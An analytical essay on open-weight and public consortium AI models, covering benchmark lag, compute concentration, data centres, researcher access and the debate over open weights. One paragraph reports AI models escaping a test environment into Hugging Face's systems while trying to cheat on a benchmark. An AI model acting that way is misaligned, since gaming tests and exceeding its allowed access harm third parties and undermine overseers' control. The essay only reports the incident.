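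Estimates for particular skills fall between those two ranges. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Factual reliability may be a bigger weakness. On a test from April that rewards knowledge and penalises made-up answers, Artificial Analysis gave DeepSeek V4 Pro −10 and Kimi K2.6 +6, while GPT-5.5 got +20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro +33.

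Another method gives a shorter estimate of the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each record-setting open model with the first closed model to reach the same score, and counts the months between their releases. In June 2026 the lag was 3.4 months. However, this measures the lag only on the day an open model comes out. If the next one takes half a year, the estimate stays the same while users of open models fall further behind.

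This method finds the widest gap in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, whereas the 17-test analysis finds the narrowest gap in January 2025, with DeepSeek R1. Both results may be right, since R1 was much better at reasoning than V3. But a single release can change the estimate a lot, so a lag measured in a single month is a poor basis for a three-year plan.

All these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released. If a closed laboratory waits six months to release its best model, an open model that is four months behind the public frontier is ten months behind the private one.

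In these comparisons, an open model also counts as having caught up even if its developers trained it on a closed model's answers. Such training makes the model useful, but the lag then partly measures how quickly its developers can copy. The lag could grow if closed companies found better ways to prevent such copying, or stopped selling access to their best models.

Consortium models lag by much more than any of these estimates. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 70B scored lower on 17 of the 19 main text tests than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model of the same size released almost two years earlier, in December 2024. Apertus can, however, interpret images and sound, which Llama 3.3 cannot, and outsiders can inspect its training data.

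### What explains the gap

Training compute explains little of the gap between Apertus and the Chinese models of a year ago. The first Apertus 70B took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, so both of these far stronger models used less compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored within a point of Grok 4 on Epoch's index, although Grok 4 used more than 100 times as much compute, on a speculative estimate.

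Part of the difference comes from the models' design. Apertus uses all its parameters for every token, while the Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of theirs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. It therefore needs less than a quarter of the computation per token that the 70B Apertus does, yet it can store far more knowledge. A consortium could adopt this design without more chips, though the finished model would need more memory to run.

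These figures understate how much compute matters because they exclude the experiments behind each released model. Compute also matters more at the frontier. Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute is about ten times the figure for Apertus, and the newest closed models have probably used more than GPT-5.

Data rules don't seem to have lowered Apertus's scores much, though critics of public AI projects might expect them to. The Apertus team excludes text with restrictive licences and removes pages from older collections if the site's owner has since opted out. Nobody has trained the same model without these rules, so their exact effect is unknown. But before post-training, Apertus 1.5 8B averaged 43.5 in factual knowledge, slightly ahead of the 42.1 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained without following the same rules. The Apertus average in reasoning, maths and code also rose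 from 34.0 in the first version to 53.1 in version 1.5 under essentially the same restrictions, so the first version's low scores must have had some other main cause, such as too little mathematical text.

The rules may reduce quality more during post-training, when many developers use stronger models as teachers. A team that ignored licence terms could copy answers from the best closed models, whereas the Apertus team uses openly available ones. To train Apertus, it collected answers from 24 models and used Alibaba's Qwen to judge which were best. So even a project meant to reduce Switzerland's dependence on foreign companies relied on one for part of its training.

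The strongest evidence points to post-training. K2-V2, an earlier model from the Institute of Foundation Models, is fully open and has 70 billion parameters, so it is a close match for the larger Apertus. Before post-training, Apertus scored higher on all four maths tests that Xu and colleagues report. After post-training, K2-V2 led on all three maths tests reported, including MATH-500, where it scored 85.8 to Apertus's 64.0. But K2-V2 did badly on IFEval, at least in these conditions, scoring 31.1 against 87.8 for Apertus. The two teams seem to have focused on different skills.

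The gap grows when models can reason at length before answering. In this mode, the 70B Apertus averaged 27.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while Olmo 3 7B, which is also fully open and a tenth of the size, averaged 74.2 per cent. Developers can therefore publish their training data and still produce a model that is good at mathematics.

Some kinds of post-training take very little compute. In one stage, the 8B Apertus produced several answers to each question and was trained to prefer the one that Qwen rated highest. This raised its average on the development tests from 49.3 to 54.8. It took less than 12 hours on 96 chips, or under 1,200 GPU hours, compared with about 225,000 for the main stages of extra pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes more compute. The 8B model was still improving when the team stopped this training, so a longer run might have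 helped.

Staff shortages are harder to measure, but a few episodes suggest that they mattered. The team left tool use out of reinforcement learning because the servers that ran the tools could not keep up. It also released the 70B model without the last stage of post-training, which was meant to bring the model's answers closer to the project's published values. Early trials of that stage had appeared to make the model worse at mathematics. After the release, the team traced the problem to mismatched settings in the program that splits text into tokens. Once this was fixed, the stage no longer harmed the model's mathematics and brought a small improvement. Apertus 1.5 had a core team of 23 people, plus many part-time contributors and advisers, and a few more engineers might have caught the error before the release.

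## Whether pooled open resources spread power over AI development

A consortium could weaken the large companies' hold on AI without having the best model. Its pooled resources could support a rival developer, make AI cheaper to use, let outsiders study how models work, or put buyers in a better bargaining position. Judging any of these effects requires a measure of concentration, and the usual measures can mislead when several small owners work together.

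### How to measure concentration

The simplest measure is the top-firm share, the percentage of a market that its largest firm holds. It takes no account of the other firms. Competition authorities reviewing mergers often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which includes everyone. To calculate it, we square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

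Suppose ten public institutions each own 0.5 per cent of the world's AI chips. Each adds 0.25 to the index, for a total of 2.5. If they pool their chips and act as a single owner with 5 per cent, they add 25, because there are nine fewer independent owners. Yet 5 per cent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100s, as much computing power as Meta's superintelligence laboratory had. The pool might therefore have been able to compete with that laboratory, which none of the ten institutions could have done alone.

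We therefore also need to count the organisations that could train a frontier model. Repeating the training of Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 206,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of the Apertus run. Each of the five leading developers had at least 600,000 in December 2025. Each of the ten institutions has only about 100,000, but together they would have far more than they need. Pooling would thus add one possible frontier developer, even though it would also raise the HHI.

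The threshold rises every year, and chips alone are not enough. Microsoft and Amazon own far more than 206,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes their internal laboratories as apparently much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. The count is therefore only a rough guide to who could compete.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Google is the largest owner of AI computing power, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Ownership therefore became more concentrated while most of the consortia were getting started.

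These figures are enough to estimate a rough HHI. Google's share contributes 625, and Meta's share of about 10 per cent contributes 100. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together hold another 36 per cent, which would add 432 if they had equal shares and more if they didn't. Allowing for smaller owners, the total is probably between 1,200 and 1,500, which is below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

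The answer changes if we measure use instead of ownership, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers probably used less than half of them. In Epoch AI's later estimates for each developer, their shares total about 38 per cent and add only about 325 to an HHI for all AI computing. If we treat the five as a market of their own, the HHI is about 2,200. Computing power can therefore look widely spread or highly concentrated, depending on whether we count companies that run recommendation systems, for example, as competitors of the five developers.

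Use of computing power may also become more concentrated. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. This isn't a forecast, but OpenAI has recently grown at about that pace.

Consortia barely affect any of these numbers. Alps, for example, has 10,752 chips, about 0.05 per cent of the world total, and adds roughly 0.003 to the ownership index.

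### The largest sites

Frontier training needs many chips close together, so the size of the largest data centres matters as well as the total. The table combines November 2026 power estimates from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) with the owners and users that Epoch AI lists. The figure for Alps includes only the combined power limit of its chips, so the whole machine uses somewhat more.

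| Site | Power (megawatts) | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 7 | ETH Zurich | Scientists in many fields |

Epoch AI estimates the electrical power of the commercial sites partly from satellite images of their cooling equipment, and expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. An error of that size could change the order of the top three, but Alps would still be roughly a hundred times smaller than any of them.

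The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The first Colossus site held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026, the record took 760,000. If a public body had planned a record-breaking machine in 2024 and taken two years to build it, the machine would have been medium-sized when it opened.

China has also struggled to keep up. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If a company of Huawei's size, with its own chips, is that far behind at a single site, a group of universities is unlikely to do better.

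### What university researchers have

Most academic researchers work on a much smaller scale. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 of them at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical researcher could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no computing cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming chips. A Swiss respondent, by contrast, looked forward to the 10,000 chips of the Swiss AI Initiative. The sample was small and the survey spread by word of mouth, so these figures are only indicative.

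*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, supports the same conclusion. It identified 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, and nearly half of surveyed authors had used more than their papers indicated, so the true median could be somewhat higher.

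Shared national computers help spread power over AI development, but strong universities use them most. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71 per cent of users and three quarters of computing time on these resources from 2014 to 2023. These figures predate the NAIRR pilot, which may have spread access more evenly. Still, a public pool can reduce companies' share of computing power while reproducing inequality between universities.

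### Another frontier developer

The most ambitious use of a pool is to train a model that can compete with the best. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is a memo from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. Its 29 contributors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, called for "AI bridge powers" to build frontier models together. These are countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little money to keep up with the United States and China alone.

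They argued that such countries must otherwise either depend on foreign AI suppliers, which could cut them off, copy their data or raise prices, or avoid foreign AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily. Joint training makes sense because the cost of developing a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it, so twenty countries can together fund a model that none could afford alone.

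Abecassis and colleagues projected how the bill would grow, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Abecassis and colleagues started with cost estimates for xAI's Grok 4 and the cluster that trained its predecessor, then applied past growth rates of 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters. The figures cover one run and one cluster, not a year's budget, and the training costs exclude staff. They advised readers to treat the figures with caution.

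The projected cluster costs already look too low. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to be complete in 2027 and estimates that it will have cost $58 billion by then, more than five times the projection for that year. The European Union's commitments to AI computing, which the memo puts at over €20 billion, would pay for less than half of one such site.

The European plans would still provide substantial computing power, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. If each chip were worth 2.5 H100s, one gigafactory could repeat Grok 4's training in less than 90 days, and all five together would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents. But according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if recent trends held. A European partnership could therefore probably match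 the 2025 frontier with a single gigafactory, but it would struggle to keep up in 2027 even if it used all five.

Abecassis and colleagues thought the partnership didn't need to match American spending, because DeepSeek and Mistral had come fairly close to the frontier with much less. They wanted it to bet on new methods, especially for making AI reliable enough for hospitals or governments to trust. This is the most promising part of the plan, but DeepSeek is a single company with a small, close-knit team. A partnership of governments would need similar focus while its members negotiated over where to put its facilities.

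The memo's view of staffing is also optimistic. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This total includes people who left their home countries years ago and now work for American companies. The partnership would have to persuade them to move back, and the companies would presumably offer them more money to stay.

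Some of the figures on national computing power are weak too. The memo gives the United States 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. These shares come from a list of known clusters that adds up to only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 7 per cent of the capacity Epoch AI counts as sold by the end of 2025. The United States surely dominates, but the Chinese and EU shares could be far off.

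Even a successful public partnership would not necessarily release its models openly. Abecassis and colleagues left that decision to the founding members and assumed for illustration that the partnership would license its models. It would then add a frontier developer but give outsiders little more than OpenAI does. Members with different interests might find it harder than a single government to agree on cutting other countries off, which would give those countries some protection.

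Project Tapestry aims to build an open model at the frontier. Its organisers claim that sovereignty means little without frontier performance, according to the AI Alliance. By that standard, no consortium has yet given its members sovereignty. Tapestry has completed only its first joint runs, so there is little sign that pooling resources has produced another frontier developer.

### Cheaper access for users

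Open models have a clearer effect on people who only want to use AI. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on an RTX 3090, a gaming chip with 24 gigabytes. Khandelwal and colleagues priced that chip at $1,300 in 2024. The 70-billion-parameter version needs 140 gigabytes, which takes at least two large A100s, priced in the same study at $19,000 each. A law firm that must keep client documents in the building could afford the chips for either model.

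Serving a whole population costs far more. OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 to serve roughly one billion users, according to Epoch AI. Based on its fleet at the end of that year, that is one chip for every 1,150 users. At the same rate, a free public assistant for Switzerland's nine million residents would need about 7,800 chips, nearly three quarters of those in Alps. Over a year it would use 68 million GPU hours, several times as much as the Swiss AI Initiative allocates to research. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, that would cost $100 million to $200 million.

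A public service could be cheaper than this if it ran a small model or if people used it less than they use ChatGPT. But the cost would recur every year, and most consortia have raised money to train models, not to run them. Abecassis and colleagues also excluded this cost from their estimates. Rising prices make the problem worse. In May, Epoch AI put the increase in the cost of a GPU hour in 2026 at about 30 per cent.

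Most users would therefore reach an open model through a company that owns chips. The large cloud companies already offer open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A school that switches from ChatGPT to Apertus on a commercial cloud stops relying on OpenAI's model but still pays the cloud company for computing. It does gain the option of moving the same model to a different cloud if the price goes up.

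There are few public figures on how many people use Apertus or Olmo, so it is hard to say how much consortium models have widened access in practice. The best evidence on adoption concerns researchers. In the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, Meta's Llama models were the most widely used, ahead of closed models such as GPT. Their sample ends in 2024, before the first Apertus came out, but it suggests that researchers will readily use a good open model and don't much mind whether a consortium or a company made it.

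### The industry letter and its critics

Companies made a broader case for open models in July 2026, when the American government was considering how to respond to strong Chinese ones. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it to oppose a possible ban. The letter had 25 signatories on the first day, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By 2 August it had 235 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI and Google had joined by then, but Anthropic had not.

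The signatories argued that open weights let many organisations build on advanced models without paying to train their own. They said this creates competition among model developers and among cloud companies, chipmakers and software firms, which should lower prices. Customers can avoid depending on one supplier, keep control of their data, and use small models for simple tasks, saving the most expensive models for hard ones. The signatories asked the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests, which is close to what many consortia do.

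The companies that signed the letter also had commercial reasons to do so. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that companies selling chips and other infrastructure gain from every additional model. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, four of the five largest owners of AI chips, all signed, so they evidently don't expect open weights to threaten their position. They may still be right that openness increases competition between models, since a company can favour competition in one market while dominating another.

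David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in a 2024 *Nature* article that open AI does not by itself make the industry less concentrated, because large companies still control the computing power, data and skilled labour needed to build and run AI. They accepted that openness can bring transparency and let people reuse and extend a system, but argued that it can also strengthen those companies. Outsiders who build on a company's free model or programming tools improve its products at no cost to it and train a workforce in its methods. The company can also cite its open releases when it lobbies against regulation.

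This criticism applies well to Llama, which Meta released while keeping its chips and its control over the next version. It applies less well to Apertus, because Swiss universities chose its data and languages, and a company that copies it gains no control over its successor. But Apertus depends on Nvidia's chips, its makers used Qwen to judge answers during training, and anyone who offers it to millions of people will probably need a large cloud company. The consortium has reduced corporate control over the model itself more than over the chips, outside models and cloud services used to build and run it.

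"Most of the world downloads the result," Yann LeCun said in the AI Alliance's announcement of Tapestry. "Almost no one shapes the process." A ministry that downloads a model can adapt it, but someone else has already chosen its training data and decided which languages it learns well. LeCun proposes letting many countries take part in training. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (2026), he acknowledged at the United Nations that most of them cannot afford or justify building a language model alone.

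His criticism also applies to consortia. A small core team built Apertus 1.5, and a Swiss teacher had little more influence on its training text than on OpenAI's. But a public consortium can offer accountability, since Swiss voters pay for the project and can complain to the institutions that run it. Tapestry would include more countries, although its coordinator would still decide how to merge their work.

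### Weights that nobody can recall

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to open weights for a different reason. As Axios summarised it, he argues that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. If a company finds that criminals are using its closed model to design attacks, it can block their accounts or change the model. The makers of an open model can publish a safer version, but they cannot make anyone install it.

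The letter's signatories conceded that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argued that restricting open models would still be a mistake, because closed models can also be stolen or misused, and defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

An incident that same month gave both sides some support. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines. The attackers were closed models, so keeping weights secret had not prevented the harm. But OpenAI could change or switch off its models afterwards, which it could not have done with copies others had downloaded.

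The disagreement is hard to resolve because Amodei's worry is that a released model can't be withdrawn, and this is also what gives users their independence. A hospital can rely on a downloaded model for ten years because the maker can't take it back. Any method of recalling dangerous copies would also let the maker, or a government pressuring it, recall the hospital's copy. Anthropic sells closed models and would probably gain from limits on open ones, but that doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

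The danger from existing consortium models seems fairly small. They trail the best open-weight models from companies, so a criminal would have little reason to choose them. The objection would be much stronger if a consortium reached the frontier. Its members would then have to decide whether to release a model that might help people carry out serious attacks, and they might well keep it closed.

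### Outside research and scrutiny

Pools have so far made a bigger difference to research. Fully open models let outsiders study how a model learns, especially when developers publish saved versions from different stages of training. Pythia includes 154 saved versions of each of its models so that others can trace when a model memorised a passage or picked up a skill. Ai2 has a tool that matches Olmo's answers to passages in its training text, which helps show where a false claim may have come from.

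Other researchers use such releases. To measure how long training takes on university hardware, Khandelwal and colleagues chose five Pythia models because the published settings let them repeat the training. They found that four A100s could train the 1-billion-parameter model in 18 days, which a doctoral student could fit into a project. The original training took 64 GPUs for three days, so their improved methods needed less than half as many GPU-days.

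Academic training experiments can also correct mistakes that companies leave behind. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links images and text. Researchers first credited much of its success to its method of learning by comparing pairs of images and captions, but later controlled experiments showed that the method mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues say this correction took three years, and they suspect that the delay led the field to settle on one approach too early.

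How much a pool helps depends on the kind of research. Only 13 per cent of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified were about pretraining. Nearly half studied how models behave when people use them, and more than a third were about post-training. For most of this work, a good open model and a few chips are enough. Ten million GPU hours would give about 285 researchers four chips each for a year, which would help far more researchers than one training run would. They would still need somebody to train the open models they study.

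The value of extra computing time is less certain. Hao and colleagues found that papers using more computing power tended to receive more citations, and that the link was stronger for total processing speed than for the number of chips. Well-equipped laboratories also tend to have famous researchers and good connections, so computing power may not be the cause of the extra citations. A later study of language-processing papers is titled *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which is compatible with the earlier finding because computing power may help on average without guaranteeing impact. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judged that wider access would help researchers but was unlikely to do much to close the divide in AI research and development.

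Findings about open models also don't necessarily apply to closed ones. If Olmo memorises rare passages after seeing them several times, a much larger closed model may do so after seeing them once. Outsiders can use Olmo to form a hypothesis, but they need access to the closed model to test it. A company can refuse that access, and a research consortium can't compel it. Lawmakers and regulators can, and the findings may still help them ask better questions.

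Pooling can also increase the number of people who know how to train a large model. Researchers who have trained models on thousands of chips can advise a government, join a start-up or check a company's claims. Some will take jobs at the largest laboratories, which then benefit from skills that the public paid to develop. On balance, pooling still makes expertise less scarce, and that expertise lasts longer than any single model.

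### Bargaining with suppliers

An open model can help people who never use it by lowering the price of closed models. Suppose a hospital group pays a company $2 million a year for a closed model. It could run an open one for $1.2 million, but the weaker answers would take up staff time worth $500,000, bringing the total cost to $1.7 million. The group can then credibly threaten to leave unless the company lowers its price to $1.7 million, which would save the group $300,000 a year without switching. If the open model improved and staff lost only $200,000 worth of time, the group could push the price down to $1.4 million.

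A consortium's model adds to this bargaining power only if it is the buyer's best alternative. If Qwen would cost the hospital $1.5 million in total and Apertus $1.7 million, Qwen sets the limit and Apertus makes no difference. Apertus would matter if the hospital couldn't use Qwen, for instance because the government had banned Chinese models or a regulator wanted to see the training data. It would also matter if companies stopped releasing strong models. A consortium is therefore partly insurance, and it may be worth funding even in years when nobody needs its model.

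Pools have much less power over the companies that sell chips and computing time. A buyer with 0.05 per cent of the world's chips can't do much about Nvidia's prices. Ten countries that together wanted a million chips would be an important customer, and could probably get a discount or earlier delivery. But their main threat would be to buy from someone else, which is difficult when most of their researchers' software runs on Nvidia chips. Nvidia made all ten of the most common types of GPU in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied.

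Alternatives to Nvidia's chips are growing slowly. In Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), the number of papers citing AMD chips rises from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, but Nvidia still dominates. Public buyers have helped a little. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that belongs to the European pool, uses AMD chips, so scientists who want time on it have to make their software work on AMD hardware. A consortium could help more by requiring its code to run on at least two makes of chip, though this would be awkward for one that depends on Nvidia's donations.

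Google has reduced its dependence on Nvidia more effectively by designing its own chips. It has the equivalent of almost 4 million H100s in these chips, according to Epoch AI. No research consortium has the money or the order volume to do the same. China's experience suggests that a country can find another supplier if it must. After the United States tightened its export controls, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. But China has a huge market and its own chip industry, and its companies still have only a small share of the world's computing power.

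Some AI companies depend on chip and cloud companies just as consortia do. Anthropic agreed this year to rent all of the first Colossus site and part of the second from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. A consortium with enough money could therefore train a frontier model without owning chips, but it would need a contract that the supplier couldn't easily break. It would also need far more money than recent pledges have provided. At the maximum rate, one year of Anthropic's rent is more than six times the $2.4 billion total that companies pledged to the Genesis Mission in October.

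Governments can buy chips more easily than they can guarantee future deliveries. Abecassis and colleagues accept that their proposed partnership would depend on continued access to American-designed chips, so an American government that disliked the project could delay it with export controls. Members would still keep their installed machines and any models they had trained, which is more than a customer of a closed AI service would keep if its supplier cut it off.
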